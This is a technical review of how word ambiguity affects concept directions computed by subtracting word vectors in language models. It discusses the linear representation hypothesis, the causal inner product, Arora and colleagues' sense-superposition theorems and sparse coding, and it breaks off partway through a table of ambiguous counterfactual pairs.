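# Words with several meanings and the concept directions computed from them

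## Word senses, word vectors and concept directions

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. It works on vectors, which are lists of typically a few thousand numbers. A concept direction is a vector that stands for one difference in meaning, such as male to female or English to French. Researchers usually compute it by subtracting one word's vector from another's, such as "king" from "queen", doing the same with other pairs, and averaging the results. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) counted 11 new papers using the term in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

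Subtracting one word's vector from another's treats each word as if it had one meaning, but most words have more than one. "King" can mean a monarch, a playing card or a chess piece. If one vector represents all of these meanings, the difference between two such vectors may include meanings the researcher didn't want.

### How common ambiguity is

A sense is one of the meanings a word form can have. For example, "tie" has a clothing sense and a drawn-match sense. Linguists call it homonymy when a word's senses are unrelated and polysemy when they are related. *Polysemy* (Haber and Poesio, 2024) gives "match", "bat" and "mole" as standard homonyms, and "school" as an example of polysemy because it can mean a building, its administration, a sports team or an institution. An ambiguous word has several senses, whether related or unrelated.

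Trott and Bergen (2023), in *Word Meaning Is Both Categorical and Continuous*, cite estimates from a 2004 study by Rodd and colleagues that about 7% of English words have unrelated meanings (homonymy) and about 84% have related meanings (polysemy). Haber and Poesio cite lower estimates of about 4% for homonymy and 40% for polysemy among frequent English words, but they also cite scholars who think that practically every content word can be polysemous.

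The wide range for polysemy probably comes more from how people separate senses than from how they count them. The verb "paint" covers portraits in oils, stripes on a parking lot and make-up on a face, and Trott and Bergen describe how the usual linguistic tests give conflicting verdicts on whether these are separate senses. Etymology does not settle such cases either, since "flour" and "flower" are now separate words but began as one. Trott and Bergen's behavioural experiments favoured a hybrid account, in which people have distinct senses and also a continuous space of meaning. Any formula that adds up a word's senses needs a list of them, which is easy to write for "bank" but requires a judgment for "paint".

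### Three kinds of vector

Static word vectors are the oldest kind of word vector. Programs such as word2vec and GloVe learn one vector per word from the words that occur around it in a large body of text, so "bank" has the same vector in a sentence about loans as in one about fishing. Differences between static vectors gave the first, though patchy, evidence for concept directions. Lee and colleagues recall that GloVe vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS).

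A large language model has two further kinds. Its vocabulary consists of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and every token y has an unembedding vector γ(y) that stays fixed once training ends. While processing a text the model also computes contextual vectors, one at each position in each layer, and these depend on whatever text the model can see from that position. The final contextual vector of a text x is its context embedding, λ(x). To predict the next token, the model takes the dot product of λ(x) with every unembedding vector (it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products) and converts the scores into probabilities by the softmax rule:

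P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y))

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": the model divides each exponential by the sum over the whole vocabulary so that the probabilities add up to one. That sum is the same for all tokens, so it cancels when one compares two of them:

log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(queen) − γ(king))

The difference between two unembedding vectors, together with the context, therefore determines the model's odds between the two words. If the right-hand side equals 2, "queen" is about seven times as likely as "king".

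Unembedding vectors have the same limitation as static vectors, because each word has only one for all its senses. The model scores "bank" with the same γ(bank) after "she rowed to the" and after "he borrowed from the", and only λ(x) differs. Contextual vectors can in principle distinguish the senses.

Findings about one kind of vector do not necessarily hold for another, because the same concept can occupy quite different parts of the two spaces. *Concepts Whisper* (2026) compares concept directions computed from unembedding vectors with directions computed from contextual ones. A direction's score is positive if it lies along the axes on which the model's vectors vary most, and negative if it lies along the low-variance axes. In four small models, concept pairs of unembedding vectors scored about +0.07 on average, against −0.10 for random token pairs. Scores for directions from contextual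 vectors fell from roughly zero at the embedding layer to −0.277 at the final layer.

### From word pairs to a direction

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, gave the subtraction method a formal basis. They define a concept as a factor of variation that is influenced by the context, influences the output, and can be changed in isolation. A counterfactual pair is two outputs that differ only in the value of one concept, such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" for the concept male to female. The definition assumes that one can tell the value of the concept from the word alone ("king" implies male), which is doubtful when the word has several senses.

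A concept W has a direction γ̄_W among the unembedding vectors if every counterfactual pair differs by a positive multiple of it. The multiple may vary from pair to pair. Real pairs satisfy this only approximately, so the estimate is a mean over n pairs, where yᵢ(0) and yᵢ(1) are the two members of pair i:

γ̃_W = (1/n) Σᵢ [γ(yᵢ(1)) − γ(yᵢ(0))]

Park and colleagues then scale the mean to length one. They tried the method on the seven-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model for 27 concepts, 22 of them from BATS. The number of usable word pairs per concept ranged from 4 (pronoun to possessive) to 63 (singular to plural), with 11 for male to female. For each pair, they computed the direction from the concept's remaining pairs and measured how far the left-out pair's difference pointed along it, with 100,000 random word pairs as a baseline. The counterfactual pairs aligned with their concept's direction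 much better than the random pairs. The one exception they name in the main experiment was thing to part, as in "bus" and "seats".

This is good evidence that the pairs for a concept have something in common, but weaker evidence of what they share, because an unintended component shared by most of the pairs would pass the same test. The lists are also too short to assume that ambiguity is rare in them. Eleven pairs contain 22 words. If those were typical English words, one or two would be homonyms and about 18 would be polysemous, based on the rates from Rodd and colleagues.

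### Causal separability and the causal inner product

Two concepts are causally separable if one can vary them freely and independently of each other. Sex and language are an example, because a word exists for every combination:

| | English | French |
|---|---|---|
| Male | king | roi |
| Female | queen | reine |

English to French and English to Russian are not separable, since an output cannot take the second value of both at once.

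If separable concepts had directions at right angles, moving along one would leave the other unchanged. But whether two directions are at right angles depends on the inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors that defines lengths and angles, and training does not single one out. If we apply any invertible matrix A to all the unembedding vectors and the inverse transpose of A to all the context embeddings, every product λ(x)·γ(y) stays the same, and so does every prediction, but the angles between concept directions can change. The ordinary dot product between two directions therefore has no guaranteed meaning.

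Park and colleagues turn the wish into a definition. A causal inner product is one under which the directions of causally separable concepts are orthogonal, that is, have product zero. To estimate it, they assume that for a token drawn at random from the vocabulary, the values of two separable concepts are uncorrelated: learning that a random word is French says little about whether it refers to a man or a woman. This narrows the candidates to a family with one free positive number per dimension. They have no principle for choosing these numbers, set them all to one, and arrive at

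⟨γ̄_W, γ̄_Z⟩_C = γ̄_Wᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ γ̄_Z

where Cov(γ) is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors over the vocabulary. Using this product amounts to rescaling the space until the vectors vary equally in all directions, an operation known as whitening, and then taking the ordinary dot product.

Under this product, most of the 27 directions in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal, while related ones, such as English to French and French to German, overlapped. The ordinary dot product also worked surprisingly well on LLaMA-2, but it failed to show this structure in a second model, Gemma-2B.

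Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024) argue in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* that near-orthogonality proves less than it seems to. They ran the code of a follow-up study, which uses the same whitening, on other material. Joy came out orthogonal to sadness, though one would expect them to be opposites. Categories filled with random unrelated objects also came out orthogonal, as did concepts in an untrained model's random vectors. This happens because random vectors in n dimensions have a typical cosine of about 1/√n. For the 4,096 dimensions of LLaMA-2 that is 1/64, so random vectors are nearly at right angles regardless of meaning.

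Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) accept the point in *When Language Representations Interact*. They computed directions for 28 pairs of Germanic and Romance languages in three newer models and found that most pairs of directions with no language in common were nearly orthogonal. They based their argument on the exceptions, which followed known relationships between the languages, and this is a sounder use of inner products. For ambiguous words, a small inner product between two concept directions hardly counts as evidence that either one is free of unintended senses.

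### What researchers do with a direction

One use of a concept direction is to measure the concept in the model's state. If the counterfactual pairs fit the definition, the log-odds between the two members of any pair are proportional to λ(x)·γ̄_W, so this number indicates which value of the concept the model is more likely to express in its next word. Park and colleagues took fragments of French and Spanish Wikipedia and found that the French-to-Spanish direction separated the two languages, while the male-to-female direction had no predictive power. They also see an advantage over a classifier trained on text. If French texts happened to be mostly about men, a classifier could learn that correlation, whereas a difference between word vectors would not. This advantage does not extend to ambiguity, which would already be in the word vectors.

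The other use is intervention, changing the output by adding a vector to λ(x). The right vector is Cov(γ)⁻¹γ̄_W, because in theory it raises the odds of the target value without changing separable concepts. After "Long live the", LLaMA-2 ranks "king" first. As Park and colleagues added more of the male-to-female vector, "queen" moved to the top and "king" eventually dropped out of the five most likely tokens. The odds between "King" and "king", which differ only in capitalisation, hardly changed.

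Marinov and colleagues also shifted the odds between words by adding language directions, but they gained only limited control over the text the models then wrote. Lee and colleagues add that the theory covers only the last layer, although experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the most effective interventions in the middle layers. They also stress that being able to read a concept from a vector does not establish that the model relies on it.

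### Senses, features and neurons

The literature on language models uses "superposition" and words beginning with "poly-" for several different things.

Sense superposition is the claim that an ambiguous word's vector is approximately a weighted sum of the vectors its senses would have if each were a separate word. For example, the vector of "tie" would combine vectors for the clothing sense, the drawn match and the word's other senses. A proof exists for static vectors under simplified assumptions.

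Elhage and colleagues argued in 2022 that a network can represent more features than its vector space has dimensions, which is called feature superposition. A feature is any property of the input that the network represents. A space of d dimensions can hold only d directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions it can hold at nearly right angles grows exponentially with d. The small overlaps between feature directions interfere little as long as few features are active at once.

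Neuron polysemanticity is the observation that a single neuron, one coordinate of the network's internal state, responds strongly to unrelated inputs, such as poetry and pictures of dice. Feature superposition would explain it, because if a network represents more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several features. But polysemanticity can also arise when there are no more features than neurons. For example, if two features have directions at right angles to each other but rotated 45 degrees from the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both features.

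So evidence for one of these is not evidence for the others. A word's vector could be a sum of its senses even in a space with more dimensions than features, and neurons can be polysemantic in a network that has only processed images. A method that separates the features in a space with more features than dimensions might not split the vector for "tie" into its senses.

### The problem in one pair

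Golechha and colleagues object that "king" and "queen" do not define a unique concept. Besides the change from male to female, the pair illustrates the change from words starting with k to words starting with q, and from one playing card to an adjacent one. The spelling difference would be a problem even if each word had only one sense, but the card interpretation arises because the words have several. The card sense appears in one of the fifteen contexts in which Park and colleagues tested the male-to-female vector: "In the deck of cards, alongside the queen is the".

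Under the softmax rule, the same difference γ(queen) − γ(king) is used to compute the odds between the two words whether they mean monarchs, as after "Long live the", or playing cards. The monarchs differ in sex, while the cards also differ in rank. "Queen" can also mean a bee, and "king" has no matching sense. If each word's vector is a weighted sum of its senses, a researcher who subtracts the two to find the direction from male to female gets the difference between the monarchs mixed with whatever the cards and the bee contribute.

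## Evidence that a word vector is a weighted sum of sense vectors

Monarchs, cards and bees mix in this way only if a word's vector really is a weighted sum over its senses. The main evidence for that concerns static word vectors and is about a decade old. Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy*, argue that the vectors from word2vec, GloVe and similar programs satisfy

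v_tie ≈ α₁ v_tie1 + α₂ v_tie2 + α₃ v_tie3 + …

where tie1 is the article of clothing, tie2 the drawn match, tie3 the physical act of tying, and none of the weights α is negative. They revised the paper until 2018, and the final version has a different theory of the weights from an earlier one.

These programs find their vectors by nonconvex optimisation, and they apply a nonlinear function, typically a logarithm, to the counts of which words occur together. So although a word's counts are the sums of its senses' counts, one would not expect its vector to be a sum of their vectors.

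### Relabelling every occurrence

No trained model contains the sense vectors, so Arora and colleagues define them by a thought experiment. A researcher would first train word vectors on a large body of text as usual, then go through the text by hand and replace every "tie" with a new token (tie1, tie2 and so on) according to its meaning in that sentence. The researcher would then train vectors for the new tokens while keeping the vectors of all other words fixed. Arora and colleagues call these new vectors the sense vectors, and they claim that the original vector for "tie" is close to a weighted sum of them.

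Under this definition, a sense vector summarises the words that occur near one sense of a word. If two senses had exactly the same neighbouring words, their relabelled tokens would get the same vector, however different their meanings.

### From a word's contexts to its vector

The theory starts from a simplified model of how text comes about. At each point the text has a topic, which the model represents by a vector c. The model draws c at random from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, and then draws a window of n words independently of each other, each with probability

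Pr(w | c) = exp(c·v_w) / Z_c

where Z_c is the sum of the exponentials over the whole vocabulary. A word is likely if its vector points in roughly the same direction as the topic, so a clothing topic favours "shoe", "jacket" and "tie". This is the softmax rule with a topic in place of the context embedding, though the vectors here are static ones and not unembedding vectors. Arora and colleagues also assume that Z_c is close to a constant times exp(‖c‖²), which is plausible if the word vectors are spread fairly evenly over all directions.

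Theorem 1 relates a word's vector to the vectors of its neighbours. The proof estimates the topic in two ways. If all we know is that the word w occurs, the expected topic is

E[c | w] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2I)⁻¹ v_w

where I is the identity matrix. If we know all n words in the window, it is

E[c | w₁, …, wₙ] ≈ (Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹ (v_w₁ + … + v_wₙ)

The second estimate uses more information, but its average over all windows that contain w must equal the first (this is the law of total expectation). Setting the two equal and solving for v_w gives

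v_w ≈ A · E[average vector of the words in a window | the window contains w]

with A = n(Σ⁻¹ + 2I)(Σ⁻¹ + 2nI)⁻¹. So one can get a word's vector by averaging the word vectors in each window around it, averaging those averages over all its occurrences, and applying the matrix A. The matrix depends on the length of the window and on how topics vary, but it is the same for every word.

A corrects for very common words. In coordinates where Σ is diagonal with entries λ, A multiplies each coordinate by (n + 2nλ)/(1 + 2nλ), which is close to 1 where λ is large and close to n where λ is small. It therefore shrinks the directions in which topics vary most, relative to the others. These directions belong to common topics and common words. When Arora and colleagues fitted A to real vectors, a direction that it shrank strongly had "with", "as" and "the" among its nearest neighbours.

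To show why this matters, they took 1,000 random Wikipedia windows containing "access" and sorted them into five clusters. The words closest to the centre of one cluster were "and", "a", "to" and "the". After they applied A to the same centre, the closest words included "accessible" and "allowing". Earlier methods had looked for senses by clustering a word's contexts, and cluster centres without A applied could make a usable sense look like noise.

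### Why the weights are frequencies

Suppose a word w has two senses, s₁ and s₂, which occur f₁ and f₂ times. By Theorem 2, as the text gets longer, the vector of w approaches

v_w ≈ f₁/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₁ + f₂/(f₁ + f₂) · v_s₂

This follows from Theorem 1. The vector of w is A times the mean of all its contexts. That mean is the average of the mean contexts for each sense, weighted by how often w has that sense. Because A is linear, applying it to the overall mean gives the same result as applying it to the mean for each sense and then taking the weighted sum. Applying A to the mean for one sense gives the vector that sense would have as a separate token. If "tie" meant clothing 700 times out of 1,000 and a drawn match the other 300 times, the weights would be 0.7 and 0.3.

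The subgroups in this argument don't have to be senses. If we divided the occurrences of "tie" into those on odd pages and those on even pages, the formula would still hold, with two nearly identical vectors. The theorem explains why a sum over senses works, but it gives no reason to prefer the dictionary's division over others.

The proof's assumptions also raise a difficulty, which is derived here from the model's own formula and is not a published criticism. The proof needs the model to hold for both the original text and the relabelled text. In the relabelled text, the probability of seeing either sense on topic c is the sum of two exponentials, exp(c·v_s₁)/Z_c + exp(c·v_s₂)/Z_c. In the original text, it is a single exponential, exp(c·v_w)/Z_c. Two exponentials with different vectors cannot add up to a single one for every c, so the model can at best hold approximately in both cases.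 Experiments are needed to determine how good the approximation is for real vectors.

### Three experiments

Arora and colleagues first tested Theorem 1 using GloVe vectors and samples of 250,000 to one million Wikipedia paragraphs. For each occurrence of a word, they averaged the vectors in the 20-word window around it, giving less weight to frequent words, and then averaged the results over all occurrences. They fitted a linear map from these averages to the GloVe vectors on two thirds of the words and used it to predict the vectors of the remaining third. The predictions had an average cosine of 0.94 with the real vectors for the smallest sample and 0.96 for the largest. Without the linear map, the cosine was about 0.58. They report similar results for word2vec and for SN, a GloVe-like method from one of their earlier papers.

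This is strong evidence for the averaging half of the argument. A linear map has many adjustable numbers, but this one was tested on words it was not fitted on. The result also doesn't depend on whether text comes from Gaussian topics, because it is a direct measurement of the relation the theorem predicts. It doesn't show whether a sense trained as a separate token would obey the same map.

The second experiment addresses that question by creating ambiguous words whose senses are known. Arora and colleagues trained vectors on Wikipedia, picked random pairs of words, and replaced both words in each pair, wherever they occurred, with one made-up word, called a pseudoword. They then trained vectors for the pseudowords, keeping the other vectors fixed, and compared them with the weighted sums that Theorem 2 predicts from the two original vectors. A perfect match would have a cosine of 1 and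 a relative error of 0. Differences in length affect the relative error but not the cosine.

| Merged pairs | Cosine, SN | Cosine, GloVe | Relative error, SN | Relative error, GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.91 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 30,000 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.51 |

The match is good with few pseudowords and clearly worse with many. Part of the decline is probably an artefact. Merging 30,000 pairs changes 60,000 words, so a pseudoword's neighbours are often pseudowords too, and the vectors from the unaltered text are no longer the right ones to add up. The row for ten pairs is therefore the cleanest test, but it averages over only ten cases.

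These cosines are also weak evidence about the weights. If two unrelated words have vectors of equal length at right angles, and one word is r times as frequent as the other, the cosine between the predicted sum and the more frequent word's vector is r/√(r² + 1). This calculation, which is not in the paper, gives 0.89 for r = 2 and 0.97 for r = 4. Word frequencies differ enormously, so random pairs will often have larger ratios. A pseudoword vector with no contribution from the rarer word could therefore still have a cosine above 0.9 with the predicted sum. The experiment supports the sum, but an average cosine cannot confirm that the rarer word contributes its predicted share.

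Random pairs also differ from most ambiguous words, because merging two unrelated words imitates homonymy, which is much rarer than polysemy. The averaging argument does not require the senses to be unrelated, so it should hold for polysemy too. Merging pairs of words with related meanings and similar contexts would test this directly.

The third experiment used real ambiguous words. WordNet, an electronic dictionary of English, gives a definition and usually some example sentences for each sense of a word. Arora and colleagues turned this text into one vector per sense, using the same averaging and linear map as before. They measured how close the word's vector came to the span of its sense vectors, which is the set of all weighted sums of them. The average cosine was between 0.72 and 0.76, depending on the method used to produce the word vectors.

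For comparison, a random vector in 300 dimensions, a common size for static vectors, has a cosine of only about 0.13 with the span of five other random vectors. The measured values are far higher, but random vectors are too easy a baseline. The definitions of unrelated words would be a fairer one, because dictionary texts about any two words share some vocabulary. A cosine of 0.75 still leaves about 44% of the vector's squared length outside the span. Some of that must be due to the short dictionary texts, which are a poor substitute for thousands of labelled occurrences. The test also does not check the weights, because the closest point in the span may have any weights, including negative ones.

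### Recovering the senses by sparse coding

Finding the senses of "tie" from its vector, v_tie, requires information from outside that vector, even if we know that v_tie is a weighted sum of sense vectors. It can be written as a weighted sum in infinitely many ways, since for any vector x, v_tie is the average of x and 2v_tie − x.

Arora and colleagues take it from the other words. The clothing sense of "tie" should be close to "shoe" and "jacket", and the drawn match close to words about sport. So they look for a limited stock of directions from which one can build every word in the vocabulary, using only a few at a time:

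v_w = α_w,1 A₁ + … + α_w,m A_m + η_w, with at most k of the weights different from zero

The A's are unit vectors (not to be confused with the matrix A) and η_w is an error term. The method, called sparse coding, searches for the directions and weights that minimize the errors over all words together. Arora and colleagues used about m = 2,000 directions, with up to k = 5 per word. Because there are far fewer directions than words, each direction must be used for many words, which rules out arbitrary choices such as x and 2v_tie − x. With k = 1, the method would reduce to ordinary clustering, in which every word belongs to a single group.

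The directions are called discourse atoms because each one corresponds to a topic in the model. Different words can share an atom, so an atom is not a sense of one particular word. The clothing atom, for example, stands in for the clothing sense of "tie" and is also a component of the vectors for "shoe" and "jacket". A typical passage combines three or four atoms.

They checked the atoms against human judgement with a test they call a police lineup. College students used eight related words to describe each sense of 200 ambiguous words, which have 704 senses in WordNet. For the tool sense of "axe" these were "handle", "harvest", "cutting", "split", "tool", "wood", "battle" and "chop". The algorithm was given a word and 20 of these descriptions, and had to pick the ones that matched the word's own senses. The rest described senses of other words. In an earlier version of the paper, when the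 algorithm picked four descriptions, 63% of its picks were correct (precision) and it found 70% of the true senses (recall). Since a word had 3.5 senses on average, random picks would give about 18% and 20%. The algorithm did about as well as graduate students who were not native speakers and had used English for seven to ten years. Three programs that find senses by clustering a graph of related words did little better than chance.

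The result did not depend on one kind of vector. Using GloVe vectors lowered precision and recall by less than one percentage point, and using word2vec vectors lowered them by 2.3 and 4.9 points. However, the scoring rule sums how similar the description is to an atom and how similar it is to the word's whole vector. Some of the success may therefore come from "tie" being close to "shoe", which one can see without splitting the vector into atoms.

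Members of the same group and their Princeton colleagues later used the atoms to help build French and Russian versions of WordNet automatically (Khodak, Risteski and colleagues, 2017, *Extending and Improving Wordnet via Unsupervised Word Embeddings*). On two new test sets of 600 words each, these versions outperformed the best earlier automatic ones on a combined measure of precision and recall. However, they found few atoms compared with the senses in WordNet, and beyond a few thousand the atoms become repetitive. For the French word "dalle", the separate WordNet entries for a flagstone and a slab were matched to the same atom, and so was an entry for a kind of flag, which "dalle" does not mean. To make finer distinctions, such as between Fox News and the film company 20th Century Fox, the researchers had to add a second step that looks for a tight cluster of words around each word-atom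 pair.

They also count an atom as a sense only if its weight is positive, but the decomposition allows negative weights. So the method does not enforce the non-negative sum it started from, and some atoms in a word's decomposition need not be senses.

### Frequency weights or logarithmic weights

In the final version of the paper the weights are the senses' shares of the occurrences. Yet the text still mentions logarithmic terms, which do not appear in either theorem. They come from an earlier version, in which Arora and colleagues derived different weights. For two words merged into one, the first r times as frequent as the second, that version has

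v_w ≈ (1 − c₁ log(1 + 1/r)) v₁ + (1 − c₂ log(1 + r)) v₂

with two small constants c₁ and c₂.

The logarithm appears because the vectors in that version are fitted to pointwise mutual information (PMI), which is the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than they would by chance. Suppose a neighbour, say "jacket", occurs only with the first of the merged words. After the merger it occurs with the new word as often as before, but the new word is 1 + 1/r times as frequent as the first word was, so the PMI falls by log(1 + 1/r). For neighbours of the rarer word, the PMI falls by log(1 + r). Even if that word is 100 times rarer, log(101) is only about 4.6, and the constant c₂ reduces the effect further.

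The two formulas differ greatly for rare senses. The table sets both constants to 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Common sense : rare sense | Frequency weights | Logarithmic weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.93 and 0.93 |
| 10 : 1 | 0.91 and 0.09 | 0.99 and 0.76 |
| 100 : 1 | 0.99 and 0.01 | 1.00 and 0.54 |

A sense that accounts for one in a hundred of a word's occurrences almost disappears from the vector if senses are weighted by frequency, but could still be half as strong as the main sense if the weights are logarithmic. The weighting therefore determines whether rare senses, as well as common ones, can distort a concept direction computed by subtracting word vectors.

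The earlier derivation depends on stronger simplifications. It assumes that no neighbour occurs with both of the merged words. That is roughly true of two random words, but not of the related senses of a polysemous word, which share much of their context. It also assumes that the original vectors fit the PMI values perfectly. Even with both assumptions, the simple form of the formula holds only if the frequency ratio is smaller than the number of dimensions. Theorem 2 avoids these assumptions, but it assumes the Gaussian model.

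The experiments do not settle the matter. In the earlier version, Arora and colleagues considered the logarithm key to their method's success because it gives less frequent senses more than their proportional share. The lineup results fit this view to some extent, since it would be hard to recover 70% of a word's senses if the lesser ones contributed very little to the vectors. Under frequency weights, a sense with a weight of 0.1 at right angles to the main sense would contribute only about 1% of the vector's squared length, less than the roughly 8% that even the best linear fit in the first experiment left unexplained.

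In *Probing for Semantic Classes*, Yaghoobzadeh, Kann and colleagues (2019) used manual annotations in Wikipedia to build a large dataset in which senses of different words belong to common semantic classes. They trained classifiers to predict a word's classes from its single static vector, which worked well for frequent senses, but the vectors did not represent rare senses well. A classifier could also tell accurately from the vector alone whether a word had one sense or several.

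Frequency weights would explain the poor classifier accuracy on rare senses, which is hard to reconcile with a rare sense having half the strength of the main one. But classifier accuracy does not measure a weight, and a sense may be hard to detect for other reasons, such as a lack of training examples of its class. On balance, the evidence favours weights that fall steeply as a sense gets rarer, but it does not establish that they equal f₁/(f₁ + f₂). Fitting the two weights for many pseudowords and plotting them against the frequency ratio could decide this. Measuring the lengths of the pseudoword vectors would also help, because for two equally frequent words with perpendicular vectors of length one, frequency weights predict a length of 0.71 and the logarithmic weights in the table predict 1.32.

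### If meaning is continuous

All of these formulas sum over a list of a word's senses, but some psychologists and linguists doubt that such a list exists. Trott and Bergen describe a view called pure exemplar theory, on which a word's meaning differs at least slightly in every context. The boy in "the boy runs" moves differently from the cheetah in "the cheetah runs", and a running clock does something different from both. Similar uses form clusters, and a "sense" is only a convenient label for a cluster. The clusters are farther apart for homonyms than for polysemous words, with no sharp boundary between the two kinds of word. If this is right, v_tie1, v_tie2 and so on do not refer to anything definite, and neither do their weights.

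The objection has force against the idea that a vector has one correct decomposition into senses. It does much less damage to the mathematics, because the proof of Theorem 2 begins with single occurrences. If a word occurs N times and u_t is the average vector of the words around its t-th occurrence, Theorem 1 gives

v_w ≈ (1/N) Σ_t A u_t

This is an average over a word's uses, and it becomes a sum over senses only when someone sorts those uses into groups. For "paint", one person may group painting portraits with painting stripes on a parking lot, and another may separate them. Both get a valid weighted sum, because the first person's vector for the combined group is a weighted sum of the second person's two vectors. So the average over uses can replace the sum over senses wherever the senses are unclear.

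Trott and Bergen's hybrid account includes both. In one version, which they call sense distillation, the mind reduces each cluster of uses to its central point, which plays the same role as a sense vector in Theorem 2, apart from the matrix A. But in the hybrid account the grouping must come from something other than distances between contexts, such as different sensory associations. An earlier study by the same researchers supports this. People judged two uses of the same sense to be more related, and the senses of homonyms to be less related, than distances in BERT, a language model from 2018, implied. If the grouping does come from something else, we cannot expect a method that uses only contexts, such as sparse coding, to find exactly the senses that people recognise.

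The average is a natural summary of "paint", whose uses lie close together, but a strange one for a homonym, because the mean of widely separated clusters falls between them, where the word is never used. Grindrod (2026), in *Transformers, Contextualism, and Polysemy*, gives an example from BERT, which starts from one fixed vector per token before taking context into account. The nearest neighbours of the vector for "rock" include "stone" (cosine 0.46), "boulder" and "cliff", but also "pop" (0.37) and "punk", as they would if the vector mixed geology and music. But this is only one word, and a list of neighbours cannot show that the vector is a weighted sum. Grindrod also points out that Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues worked with static vectors, so it remains to be seen whether the fixed token vectors of newer models mark ambiguity in the same way.

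Describing a word by its uses instead of its senses changes what it means for a difference vector to contain an unintended meaning. "Queen" may have no definite number of senses, but a researcher looking for the direction from male to female can still say which of its uses are about a woman and which are about a card or a bee. The researcher then groups the uses according to the concept under study. If Theorem 2 gives the correct weights, the weight of the unwanted part is the share of the word's occurrences outside the intended group.

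## What a counterfactual pair means when a word has several senses

To group the uses of "queen" by concept, a researcher has to know which of them have a counterpart among the uses of "king". The definition of a concept direction has no such step, because it pairs words and not uses. Park and colleagues can pair words because they assume that one can read the value of a concept off the output word. From there they reach a direction as follows:

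1. The context influences the value of the concept, which in turn influences the next word.
2. The next word determines the value ("king" implies male).
3. So one can specify the concept by listing pairs of words that differ only in its value.
4. The unembedding vectors in every pair differ by a positive multiple of γ̄_W, so the log-odds between the two words are a positive multiple of λ(x)·γ̄_W.
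5. Because each word has one value, these are also the log-odds between the two values of the concept, given that one of the two words comes next.

An ambiguous word breaks the assumption that the next word determines the concept's value. "Count" can mean a nobleman or begin the phrase "count the votes", so it doesn't imply that anyone is male. The algebra still holds without that assumption, but a list of word pairs no longer specifies a concept, and the odds between two words may not equal the odds between two of the concept's values.

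Park and colleagues use the assumption again to prove that adding a vector can change one concept without changing another. They suppose that the next word is "king", "queen", "roi" or "reine", and replace every statement about a concept's value with one about which of these words comes next. The replacement is valid only if each word has a single value for each concept.

### Several meanings, one token

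Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, make the same assumption more formally. In their model, a text such as "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes some yes-or-no concepts (royalty) and leaves others open (sex). Once the open concepts have values, the full list of values determines the next token. They assume, "for simplicity", that two different lists never lead to the same token.

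An ambiguous word is exactly the case they exclude. Their counterfactual pairs are pairs of lists that differ in one entry, so these remain well defined even if words are ambiguous. What fails is the step from lists to tokens. If several senses s share the token y, the model's probability for the token is a sum:

P(y | x) = Σ P(s | x), over all senses s written as y

Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, drop the assumption and allow many combinations of concepts to produce the same text. They require only that the context and the token together nearly determine the concepts. Under further conditions, they prove that λ(x) is approximately a linear function of the log-probabilities of the concept combinations. This is promising for ambiguous words, since context often makes clear which sense is meant.

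However, the theorem is about context vectors, and it doesn't show that the difference between two unembedding vectors is free of other senses. It also requires the tokens used in the proof to have almost the same distribution over concepts. The two members of an ideal counterfactual pair have distributions that don't overlap at all, so the proof cannot use both.

### Which ambiguous pairs are defined

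Whether an ambiguous pair is a counterfactual pair depends on which senses of the first word have a counterpart among the second word's senses. The classification below is derived here and does not come from a published study.

| Pair | Intended concept | Senses for which the pair is defined |
|---|---|---|
| count, countess | male to female | One: the noble title |
| light, dark | pale to dark | One: shade |
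| light, heavy | light to heavy | One: weight |
| mole, moles | singular to plural | Several: animal, spy, spot on the skin |
| walk, walks | verb to third person | One: the verb |
| bread, pain | English to French | One: the French "pain" |
| table, table | English to French | Undefined |
| king, queen | male to female | One: monarchs |

**Homonyms.** Only the nobleman sense of "count" has a female counterpart, "countess". The verb has no value for sex, so the pair doesn't apply to it, but the verb still contributes to the vector of "count". "Mole" is also a homonym, but the pair "mole" and "moles" causes no difficulty because every sense of the word forms its plural in the same way.

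In *Principled Disambiguation*, Justeson and Katz (1995) studied five common adjectives that have different opposites in different senses: "hard" (easy, soft), "light" (dark, heavy), "old" (new, young), "right" (left, wrong) and "short" (long, tall). In a random sample of 100 adjectival uses of "light", 31 meant "not dark" and 67 meant "not heavy". They needed 444 sentences containing "light" to find those 100, because they left out nouns, verbs and fixed expressions. So "light" was an adjective meaning "not dark" in about 7% of the sentences. The pairs light/dark and light/heavy are each defined for one sense of "light", but γ(light) is the same vector in both subtractions.

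"Walks" is both the third person of the verb "walk" and the plural of the noun. The pair "walk" and "walks" is therefore valid for two concepts, verb to third person and singular to plural, and its difference vector is the same on either list. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, noticed this pair in an older test set. For the inflection and word-formation lists in BATS, they excluded words that WordNet assigns to more than one part of speech. They kept such words in the semantic lists, because an animal list without "dog" and "cat", which are also verbs, would consist mostly of rare words like "aardvark". ChatGPT-4 generated the pairs for eight of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, including English to French, so this filter did not cover those pairs.

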